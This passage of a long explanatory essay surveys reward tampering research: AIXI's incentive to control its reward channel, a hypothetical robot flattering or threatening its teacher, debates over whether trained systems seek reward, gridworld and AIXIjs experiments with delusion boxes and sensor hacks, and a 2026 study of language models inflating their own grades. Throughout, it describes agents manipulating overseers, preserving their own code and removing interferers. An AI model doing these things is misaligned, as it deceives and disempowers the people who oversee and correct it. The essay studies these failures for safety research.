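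AIXI satisfies the first two by definition. The third depends on the lengths of the two programs on the universal machine the builder chooses, and the fourth depends on the horizon and on what the agent's actions can affect. Wyeth and Hutter are therefore a little cautious, writing that AIXI would "arguably" seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose.

### Teachers, threats and drugs

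Ten years before his paper with Cohen and Osborne, Hutter listed how he expected his humanoid robot to behave. He asked whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answered "likely no", because the robot would then die and its long-term reward would be small.

This reasoning applies only to hacks that shorten the robot's life. Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left and would get a total reward of 500 by working, at 0.5 per step. If it uses a hack that gives it 1 per step but leaves it unable to recharge, and it stops after 100 steps, it gets only 100. If it can hack its reward and still keep itself running, it gets 1,000. The agent in the 2022 argument secures both its survival and its reward channel, so Hutter's reason for optimism doesn't apply to it. Hutter had already qualified his answer by referring readers to work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who studied agents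 that can tamper with their own inputs.

Hutter also expected the robot to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Manipulation doesn't endanger the robot, because the teacher keeps charging its battery. It also requires no knowledge of electronics, because she presses the button herself.

Flattery is a particularly easy way for AIXI to test whether the reward depends on the room or on the teacher's mood. It takes a moment, and few teachers would switch a robot off for it. A threat is riskier because, if it fails, the teacher may switch the robot off. AIXI would therefore probably begin with flattery and use threats only once it could predict how she would react. Flattery is also harder to detect than a card in front of a camera, since a teacher swayed by it believes she pressed the button because the room was tidy.

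Hutter adds that many of these answers probably depend on how people raise the robot. He thinks a robot raised to believe that death leads to maximal reward forever would probably kill itself, while one raised to expect minimal reward after death would not. The robot cannot test either belief without dying, so its upbringing may determine what it does. Its beliefs about a button or a camera are less stable because it can test them.

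### Whether a trained system seeks reward at all

The agent discussed so far deliberately pursues reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes that training produces such agents. He has in mind systems in which the training program uses rewards to adjust the agent's parameters, making the computations that led to a reward more likely to run again.

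Turner describes an agent that people reward for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens computations about trash, such as one that leads the agent to grab anything that looks like trash. Suppose the agent later finds out that a button controls its rewards. Training has never strengthened any thoughts about pressing the button, so the agent has no particular urge to press it. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons, and then it would put away less trash.

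Turner accepts that an agent that hit the button by accident early in training could learn to press it. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

One of Cohen's interviewers compared this view to dog breeding. If a breeder always breeds from the dog that performs a trick best in a litter of ten, later generations will perform the trick well, but none of the dogs has to know or care about the breeder's choices.

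Cohen answered that it might help to avoid the word "reward". The relevant features are that the agent treats some observation as evidence about what it should pursue and that it can interfere with that observation. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar game after another must treat the score as such evidence. He also finds it implausible that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to. He would describe a chess program that "just wants to win" as one that believes reward comes from winning. He prefers this wording because it shows how strongly the program must be biased towards the distant hypothesis.

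Critics have replied that knowing where reward comes from is different from wanting it. A player may read the score to learn what a game is about and still not want points from cheating. A monk may know that a drug would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and refuse it because he knows it would change what he cares about. Both satisfy Cohen's first assumption without tampering. Cohen answers that motives don't affect the prediction, because an agent that learns from its reward what success is, and then pursues success, is optimising reward for whatever reason. This doesn't quite meet the objection. The player who won't cheat pursues the score that honest play would have brought, which differs from the recorded score exactly when tampering becomes possible.

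AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* leaves this question open for future systems. The possibilities it lists include goals that correlated with reward during training but don't maximise it in new settings, and goals that depend on what the system learned from internet text before any reinforcement.

Byrnes thinks either outcome is possible, depending on the training set-up. In 2025 he described a plan he calls reward button alignment, for a future brain-like agent that learns continuously and plans with a model of the world. The designers remove the agent's other drives, connect its reward function to a physical button, and press the button a few times where the agent can see it. The press is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward, so the agent learns to want it, much as an animal learns to want an addictive drug.

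The designers can then offer to press the reward button in return for a working app or a better solar cell. If the agent mistakenly wanted any red button pressed, it would soon learn that pressing the others brings no reward.

Byrnes distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward itself. An agent that wants the button pressed has settled on the button row of the first table. Byrnes calls his own plan terrible because an agent able to seize the button would probably also want to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

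If the designers hide the button and deliver the reward right after a good action, the agent may come to value the action itself, as Turner expects. Byrnes doesn't trust this version either, because he thinks the agent would learn to value seeming to complete its tasks and to avoid getting caught misbehaving. He attributes part of their disagreement to having different algorithms in mind, since Turner was mostly thinking of methods that adjust a policy without a model of the world.

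### Planning over reward and learning from it

Turner's objection doesn't apply to AIXI, because rewards don't adjust AIXI's parameters and it chooses its actions by the rewards it predicts. In the worked example, AIXI covers the camera even though it has never done so before and has only ever received rewards of 0.5, never 1.

A policy shaped only by past rewards can't do this. If it covers the camera by chance once in 10,000 steps, it takes 10,000 steps on average to receive the first reward of 1 that would reinforce that behavior. If it never covers the camera, training can't reinforce it.

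The monk refuses the drug because he judges a future with it by what he cares about today. AIXI has no such reason to refuse tampering, since it judges every future by the rewards in it and has no other goal that tampering could threaten.

The approximations of AIXI fall between these cases. MC-AIXI-CTW plans over predicted rewards, but its context trees can't infer the effect of putting a card in front of a camera. AIQI doesn't model its environment, so it can learn what reward covering the camera brings only by covering it, which its random exploration will eventually make it do. An approximation with a model class rich enough to describe cameras and wires could reach AIXI's conclusion before touching either.

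## Experiments in which agents can alter their reward signal

To test whether an agent will tamper with its reward channel, researchers have to let it alter part of that channel. Most have done so in gridworlds, which are simulated floors of square tiles where a tile can represent a camera or a line of code. The ways the agent can tamper depend on which part of the channel the designers expose.

### Three places to tamper

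In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider an agent that gets its reward from a scoring program. The agent can tamper with the program, the program's inputs, or the feedback that people use to train or correct the program.

Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a certain sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update that makes its scoring program always return the maximum. A self-driving car could find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. All three agents are hypothetical, but the Super Mario bug is real.

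In one of their gridworlds, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ should be 1 and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ should be −1. At the start, the program rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both values. But each value also has its own tile, and the agent flips the value's sign by stepping on it. The agent gets the most reward by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything. A diamond and a rock in the goal area then give a reward of 2 per step, instead of the intended 0. Walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as tampering, in this case with the feedback.

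In a second gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the program counts the diamonds the agent can see in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent would do in these worlds but do not train one. They also point out that nobody can recognise tampering with a reward function from the mathematics of an environment alone. Using a tile that flips a sign can count as tampering only once the designers have declared that the tile represents part of the scoring program and said how they want the agent to treat it. The burning boat in Coast Runners did not tamper in this sense, because it collected points under the rules the programmers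 had written.

### A device between the world and the sensors

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that can program a "delusion box" placed between the world and its sensors. The box runs the program on the world's output and passes the result to the agent. The agent chooses a program at every step, as part of its action. Until the agent first chooses one, the box passes everything on unchanged.

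Ring and Orseau ask what four agents would do with the box. All four learn and plan much as AIXI does, but each maximises something different.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | rewards | sets its reward to the maximum | a short calculation |
| Goal-seeking | the chance of reaching a goal early, judged by its observations | produces observations that meet the goal | a short calculation |
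| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next input | produces a sequence that is easy to predict | an informal argument |
| Knowledge-seeking | what it finds out about its environment | does not use it all the time | an argument about an agent that already knows its environment |

They call these claims "statements" and back them with "arguments", a deliberately weaker standard than theorems and proofs. The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is easy to follow. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Setting the reward to 1 brings at least $p$ on average. Leaving the box alone brings at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box always pays 1. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

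$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If ordinary work brings 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident, so the calculation doesn't explain how the agent finds the box.

For the goal-seeking agent, a goal loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, while three well-chosen observations would satisfy the goal's definition. The agent then uses the box if it assigns the box a probability above $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%.

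A prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns how its world works, and more of them in a complicated world. It makes fewer mistakes learning that a box can set its inputs than learning everything behind the box. Once it believes the box exists, it can have the box send an endless sequence of zeros and predict each one correctly.

The reward-seeking agent has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the world through its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite those observations, so they can no longer see the world.

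The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility from percepts that rule out hypotheses about its environment. Since it wrote the program in the box, the program's output teaches it nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau make this argument only for an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave the same way. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. However, such an agent has no reason to do useful tasks that teach it nothing, such as tidying a room it already understands.

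Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent may also stop exploring when it encounters noise. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) put a tile that gives off random percepts next to the starting point of three knowledge-seeking agents. Two of them, which look for percepts they consider improbable, stopped exploring and watched the noise. The third, which values a percept only if it changes the agent's beliefs, explored normally. Ring and Orseau's agent also looks for improbable percepts, but their environments are deterministic and so contain no noise.

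In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gives itself the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something replaces the program that operates the box. For a special case with one possible replacement, Ring and Orseau derive that the agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent built solely to preserve its own code. This derivation also assumes that the agent knows its environment, but they think it is reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave similarly.

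### A tile with the largest possible reward

Aslanides's AIXIjs runs AIXI-like agents in a web browser. In its demonstration of reward tampering, the agent searches a maze for a reward dispenser. The maze also contains a blue tile where the agent can modify its own sensors. After the agent steps on this tile, every percept carries a reward equal to the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$.

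The agent weighs gridworld models instead of AIXI's programs, and plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures. At first it explored the maze and looked for the dispenser. When the blue tile came within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to it. From then on, every action brought the same enormous reward and the agent did nothing useful.

The demonstration's design largely determined its result. Aslanides writes that tampering is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for such an agent to do, and he designed the demonstration to illustrate this. The reward is so large that an agent that gave the tile a one-in-a-billion chance of working would still expect ten million from a single step. He reports no success rates.

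The agent also turned towards the tile before ever stepping on it, so its models must already have predicted what would happen there. It did not have to infer from its percepts that its reward depended on something it could alter, and that inference is the part of Cohen's argument that needs the most assumptions. The demonstration does show the effect of the horizon, because the agent did its intended task until its plans could reach the tile.

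### Rewards that are wrong in some places

In the models described so far, the agent maximises whatever number it receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked whether an agent could pursue the intended task even though some of its rewards are wrong. In their model, the agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which measures the intended task, and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

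$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. $C_s$ gives 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and leaves the reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

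Without further assumptions, no agent can do well on this measure. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 when it bakes a cake.

| | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor works | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cake | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the mirror world the sensor misreports both rewards, and the robot observes the same numbers. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues construct such a mirror world for every environment and use it to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

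The problem becomes easier under the assumptions that only a few states can be corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, a reward maximiser can fail, because it goes wherever the observed reward is highest, and that may be a corrupt state such as the shower.

An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can fail just as badly. It has no way to find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed value that it thinks best indicates a high true reward, and a corrupt state may show that value. In the worst case, either agent misses $1 - 1/n$ of true reward per step, where $n$ is the number of states that could be corrupt, or 0.96 with 25 such states.

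The experiments used Aslanides's software and a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, with observed and true rewards of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. None of the agents was a version of AIXI. Q-learning estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its softmax variant chooses more randomly. The quantilising agent visits every tile, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. The table gives average rewards per cycle after a million cycles, over 100 runs.

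| Agent | Observed, 4 goal tiles | True, 1 goal tile | True, 2 goal tiles | True, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

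With four goal tiles, Q-learning and the quantilising agents had indistinguishable observed rewards, although Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents got much more true reward on average, but their results varied widely between runs because a run that ends on the corrupt tile yields almost none.

With one goal tile, only that tile and the corrupt tile reach any of the three thresholds, so a quantilising agent should choose the goal tile half the time and average about 0.45. Puzzlingly, all three averages are lower, and two are far lower. The experiment therefore provides evidence for choosing at random only in cases where good tiles clearly outnumber corrupt ones.

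### Why a second opinion helps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for being in the shower only while it is in the shower, where its sensor short-circuits. If it could also learn about that reward while in the kitchen, the short circuit would not affect what it learned there. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot the value of showering, or the robot could learn it from a story.

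Suppose the robot knows that at most $q$ states distort the verdicts it receives in them. If it can get a verdict on the shower from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote must be right, since at most $q$ of the votes are wrong. If at most one state is corrupt, three states are enough, for example the shower, the kitchen and the hall. Two are enough if their verdicts agree, since both verdicts could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

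A single state that the designers have made safe, such as their laboratory, is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these two conditions, the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time.

The proof assumes that errors depend on where the robot is when it receives the verdict. A teacher who thinks a room is tidy when the clothes are under the bed will give the same wrong verdict whether the robot is in the kitchen, the hall or the laboratory, so a majority vote will also be wrong. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot change the corruption function. A robot with a picture taped to its lens carries the distortion into every room. The 2017 paper leaves agents that build themselves a delusion box as an open question.

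### Language models that grade their own work

The delusion box, the AIXIjs maze and the corrupted grid date from a period when researchers could study reward tampering mostly on paper or in toy worlds. More recent experiments use language models, which developers increasingly ask to evaluate their own output during training.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They measured the accuracy of the summaries with ROUGE, a score based on how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

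Africa and Ting compared three arrangements. In the control, the model only answered, and its reward was an external score of the answer. In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score still determined the reward. In the "selfgrade" arrangement, this self-assigned grade was the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

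They first prove that if one action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest work brings at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$, an optimal agent will take that action. Taking it now beats working now by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, whatever the discount. A model that can grade itself has such an action, because it can write down a 1 under any answer.

The training results broadly agree. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The next table shows grade inflation, which is the average grade minus the average accuracy.

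| Task | Grade is the reward | Grade has no effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

On the summaries, the link between grade and reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and the models were badly overconfident even without it. Some of that overconfidence may come from measuring quality with ROUGE, which gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. On the film reviews, which have clear right answers, nearly all the inflation came from the link.

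Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while giving itself inflated grades, whereas Llama mostly stopped attempting the task. Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate grades at this scale. They warn that a model with greater situational awareness might inflate its grades anyway, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

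The experimenters had given these models control of the reward channel, so the models did not need to discover a weakness in it. They did not need a plan either, because the training method makes whatever brought more reward more likely. If a model sometimes gives itself 0.7 and sometimes 0.9, then 0.9 gradually replaces 0.7, and any higher grade that turns up by chance replaces 0.9.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports tampering in agents that are not language models. Their reward came from a satiation signal, which rewards an agent for relieving a need, much as eating relieves hunger. The total reward this signal could give was provably capped. The agents learned with PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy in small steps. In both tasks, they relieved their needs directly and left the task unsolved, although solving it would have been optimal at every setting the researchers checked.

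A satiation signal that the agents could refill themselves worked worse than no signal. A modest penalty for refilling was enough to get the agents back to the task. The researchers preregistered their predictions and report that nine failed, which makes the results that held up somewhat more credible than if they had reported only successes.

### From trained models to planners

If AIXI knew the environment of these PPO agents, it would compare the total reward for each plan and solve the task instead of tampering, because solving the task yields more. The PPO agents tampered because of the way they learned, so tampering by a trained system doesn't prove that it has worked out the best way to get reward. A trained system can also fail to tamper when tampering would yield more reward, as with Turner's agent that never learns to press a button it has never tried.

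The experiments with trained models are most informative about approximations such as AIQI that, like those models, learn from rewards they have already received. Africa and Ting's results suggest that if such an agent can write its own reward, it can learn to inflate it without a large model or long training.

These experiments are less informative about a planner like AIXI, which can decide to cover a camera based only on a prediction of what will happen. Llama and Mistral wrote grades from the first round and received rewards for them, so they did not need to predict the effect of an action they had never tried.

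A test closer to AIXI's situation would give a planning agent a long stretch of unaltered rewards, let it learn from ordinary percepts how the rewards reach it, and then put the camera or the wire within its reach. AIXIjs used a planning agent whose models already included the effect of the blue tile. The language models did learn, but their training text included human descriptions of tests, scores and cheating. AIXI starts without such text and has to get the same knowledge from its percepts.

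A language model that leaves its reward channel alone would not show that AIXI would do the same. Training may never have rewarded the model for tampering, or may have penalised it for trying. In Africa and Ting's honest arrangement, a higher grade brought no extra reward, so training did not favour higher grades. A planner in that arrangement would also gain nothing from its grade, but it could still look for a way to change the external score.

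## Where the agent's body ends and its environment begins

In these gridworlds, the designers decided which tile stood for a camera and which for the scoring program, but a robot's parts aren't labeled this way. Suppose Hutter's robot puts away the last shirt. A camera films the tidy room, a chip in the robot's casing grades the picture 0.8, a cable carries the grade to a memory cell, and the planning program copies the cell into one of its variables. AIXI's formula uses a single symbol, $r_k$, for this whole chain.

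As long as every part works, the cable, the memory cell and the variable hold the same number, so it doesn't matter which one we call the percept. Suppose that radiation flips the memory cell's top bit, which is worth 0.5, just before the program reads the cell. The cable carried 0.8, but the program reads 0.3. AIXI then discards every environment hypothesis that predicted 0.8, including those that describe the room and the grading chip correctly but leave out the radiation. For the purposes of learning, then, the percept is the number that the program reads at the end of the chain.

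Drawing the boundary at the agent's program works only if one can tell where the program starts, and the grading chip runs code too. If the builder counts this code as part of the environment, the agent receives a grade and has to learn what it depends on. If the builder counts it as part of the agent, the agent receives only pictures and scores them by a rule it already has. The grade is then the output of a utility function, and there is no reward signal. These may be two descriptions of the same circuits in a finished robot, but they are different designs for someone building AIXI, because the mixture has to predict grades as well as pictures in the first and only pictures in the second.

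Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, studies a similar choice about whether to count a data preprocessing step as part of the agent or the environment. The optimal values generally differ between the two. Many algorithms behave the same wherever one draws the boundary, but many proofs about them rest on assumptions that hold under one boundary and fail under another. A builder can therefore lose a guarantee by redrawing the boundary, even if the machine stays the same.

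### A rule that depends on what the agent can change

Sutton and Andrew Barto offer a general rule in their reinforcement learning textbook, in a passage that *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reproduces. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. The boundary therefore usually lies inside the robot's body. Motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, because the program can send a command to an arm but cannot make a jammed arm move. They also count the reward as external, although something inside the body presumably computes it.

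For a robot that cannot reach its own circuits, the rule puts the room, the camera, the cable and the memory cell outside the agent. If the robot learns to open its case and set the cell to any value, the cell becomes part of the agent under the same rule. A number that the agent sets for itself is part of what it does rather than something it receives, so the robot no longer has a reward signal in the old sense. If the builder then glues the case shut, the cell becomes part of the environment again, although neither the formula nor the wires have changed at any point.

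The rule is also circular, since one has to know which part is the agent before asking what it can change. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that in a program written as one long series of statements, it is not always clear which lines are the agent. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, accepts a moving boundary and suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can evolve as the agent's control and understanding grow. That is a reasonable way to describe learning, but it is less useful to someone worried about reward tampering, because once the robot gained full control of its reward cell, the tampering would count as ordinary movement of a body part.

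Sutton and Barto's rule makes more sense as an instruction to the builder, who must keep the reward out of the agent's control for the boundary between agent and environment to stay where it is in the theory.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can find an agent's boundary by inspecting the machine alone. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They claim that each property depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and they call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

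The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how the boundary can shift. A person holding a stick may use it to feel the way or to hit something, and the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. Whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model. Goals are even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if that were its goal, and a reward of zero at every step is consistent with any behaviour. To call one goal meaningful and another idle, an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Adaptation is also ambiguous, because a fixed table that assigns an action to each input changes its output whenever the input changes, even though the table itself stays the same.

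Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. They also concede that the boundary may be a special case. Drawing the boundary around the person and the stick arguably picks out a different system, which would be expected to have different properties.

The argument limits what a builder can discover, but the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on the observer's frame. A voltage on the reward wire changes the robot's next action under every frame. The frame determines whether the observer calls that voltage a percept, a fault or an act of the robot, and hence whether a theorem about AIXI applies.

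### Exposing the agent part by part

A builder can also leave open where the true boundary lies and ask what the agent gains as it becomes able to affect more of its own parts. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI and uses diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent is dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they also directly affect its rewards, observations or beliefs.

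| Stage | What the reward is computed from | Newly exposed parts that are worth altering | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts exposed | the state of the world | the reward signal | yes |
| The functions that produce percepts exposed | the state of the world | the reward function | yes |
| Reward computed from observations | what the agent observes | the observations and the function that produces them | yes |
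| Reward computed from beliefs | what the agent believes about the world | the beliefs and the program that updates them | no |

The agent can tamper with its observations from the start, but in the first two stages it gains nothing by faking them, because no arrow runs from observations to reward. The third stage has that arrow, so the agent gains by faking them. Most real reward channels are like the third stage, because whatever grades the room must first observe it.

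The last stage comes from a proposal to stop such faking by basing reward on the agent's beliefs. A robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can shut its eyes. If its reward depends instead on how much dirt it believes there is, shutting its eyes doesn't help, because a robot that updates its beliefs sensibly won't conclude that the dirt has gone. But the belief is also a number in memory, and a robot that can edit its memory can store whichever belief gives it the most reward. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly could ever do this.

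Majha and colleagues adapted Aslanides's AIXIjs maze and built versions of its blue tile that replaced the reward function, filled every observation with reward dispensers, or replaced the function that produces observations. In grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, the agents consistently used the tile when the planning horizon was long enough, and sometimes missed it when the horizon was too short. Majha and colleagues report no success rates. As in Aslanides's own demonstration, the agents knew the position of everything except the dispenser from the beginning, so they did not have to discover the tile.

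The diagrams also need a boundary. Majha and colleagues say that where to draw the line between the state of the world and the observation is a difficult modelling choice, and they assume that the action and observation channels are objectively given. None of their stages exposes the program that chooses the actions.

### A game that depends on the agent's own code

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised a game to show what goes wrong when that program matters. It concerns AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a computing time $t$ per cycle. The game lasts five steps on a grid with two cells. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega stands in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. Rob's reward is the value of everything in the left cell at the end,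 if Rob is there.

Omega will drop its cargo in the third step if Rob has committed to dropping its own. Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it reads only the first eight registers of Rob's memory. These must contain a short program that will clearly drop the cargo on the next turn and then wait. A tiny hand-written program wins the game by moving right, setting the registers, making the trade, picking up the \$100 and going home.

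AIXI*tl* never gets the \$100, no matter how many times Rob replays the game with its memory intact. AIXI*tl* can act only by writing to Rob's output register. The other registers hold AIXI*tl* itself, and none of its actions can rearrange them. To pass the inspection, Rob would have to stop running AIXI*tl* for a turn.

Critics of the argument said the problem lay in how the program's output was wired. Every robot needs a component that turns the program's output into movement, and if this component has no code for "move right", no program can move the robot right. One could instead connect the output to all the registers. Soares answered that the machine's first action might then overwrite AIXI*tl*, and the theorems about AIXI*tl* would no longer apply to the machine.

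Another critic proposed a workaround. AIXI*tl* runs on a virtual machine, and its action is a complete program for the robot. The robot saves a backup of AIXI*tl*, runs the new program, and reloads the backup when that program ends. To AIXI*tl*, this is an ordinary exchange of actions and percepts. Since Omega reads only eight registers, the backup could be stored in the others. But AIXI*tl* has no control over the backup, and an opponent who required a register used for the backup to be empty would bring the difficulty back.

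The backup proposal seems to me to satisfy the game's rules as written, and it shows that AIXI*tl* loses because somebody left an output off the list of its actions. A builder who knows about that output can add it, so the game doesn't reveal a flaw in how AIXI*tl* learns. But a physical computer has other outputs that nobody listed, such as its heat, its power consumption and the readable contents of its memory.

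Soares also has an example involving heat, which Wyeth (2025) discusses in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. A box holds ten prizes and gives each agent one, but an agent that does an enormous computation can crack it open and take all ten. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets hot. Wyeth doesn't find the example convincing. He argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs will learn the consequences of running them, and that the test is unfair to one without that control. He adds that the details depend on where one draws the boundary around the approximation.

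### Damage to the agent's own computer

Wyeth considers a different case more serious. A robot cleans up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its processor, so the robot does something other than what it chose. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so each time it would plan to behave properly once inside.

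The same feature underlies a well-known worry that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI can consider a hypothesis that simulates the room, including a computer that behaves much like AIXI. But every hypothesis takes the next action as an input. The simulation can follow the physics from the room to the camera and into the computer, but no further, because the action comes from AIXI's formula and not from the simulated processor. Actions can therefore keep arriving even after that processor is smashed in the simulation.

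AIXI can still learn to protect some of its hardware, because its actions stop having effects if the motor cable breaks, and its rewards change if the reward line breaks. But in its model, the processor computes nothing that anyone needs, while it heats the casing and draws current from the motor controller's power supply. A thorough engineer who found such a component would remove it. Defenders of AIXI reply that it would treat the whole casing as a sealed box that has to stay intact. That seems right for an agent with a coarse model of itself, but the danger of it removing its processor would then grow as the model became more detailed.

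Hutter does not expect AIXI to drop an anvil on itself, on the grounds that people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got through life unharmed. Critics of the comparison point out that people feel pain, and that those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Rewards from sensors on the robot's body could serve the same purpose as pain, and AIXI can learn to avoid damage long before it knows what the sensors measure.

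Wyeth and Hutter also devised a variant that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, it uses its past percepts to recompute which actions it would have chosen, and plans as though its record contained those actions. Suppose engineers interfere with the processor briefly and harmlessly, and the agent sees in a mirror that its arm moved left when it had chosen to move it right. It can attribute the difference to something in the world that sometimes changes its actions. From enough such episodes, it can infer that a falling anvil would change them permanently.

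Rewards cannot be repaired this way. The agent can recompute its actions because the formula determines them, but it cannot calculate what a past reward should have been. If radiation changes a reward of 0.8 to 0.3, hardened AIXI receives 0.3, like any other agent.

### From physics to percepts

AIXI has no way to represent the thought "that computer is me". What it can have is a hypothesis in two parts, a program that simulates the physical state $S(t)$ of the world and a rule $f$ that reads the percept off that state:

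$$e_t = f(S(t))$$

Such a rule is called a phenomenological bridge because it maps physics to what the agent experiences. The agent has to learn this rule, which specifies where the reward is located, at least from the agent's side.

Suppose the robot's reward is stored as a charge on a small capacitor. One possible $f$ reads the electric field at a fixed point in the robot's casing. Another reads the charge on that particular capacitor, wherever it goes. A third ignores the electronics and measures how tidy the room is. While the robot works normally, all three give the same rewards.

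These rules give different predictions when somebody destroys the robot. The capacitor no longer exists, but there is still a field at the point where it used to be, and the room is still tidy or untidy. An agent that believes its reward is read from the field will expect readings to keep arriving, and perhaps good ones. An agent that believes its reward depends on the room may accept its own destruction if the room stays tidy afterwards. $f$ has nothing to read only under the rule that follows the capacitor, and the prediction then depends on what the program does in that case.

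Cohen's agent could tell the box from the camera by holding up a card. It can test some bridges in the same way, for example by moving the capacitor. But it cannot try out destruction and learn from the result, so its choice among these three rules may depend on which takes the fewest bits to write down.

### Putting the agent inside the universe's computation

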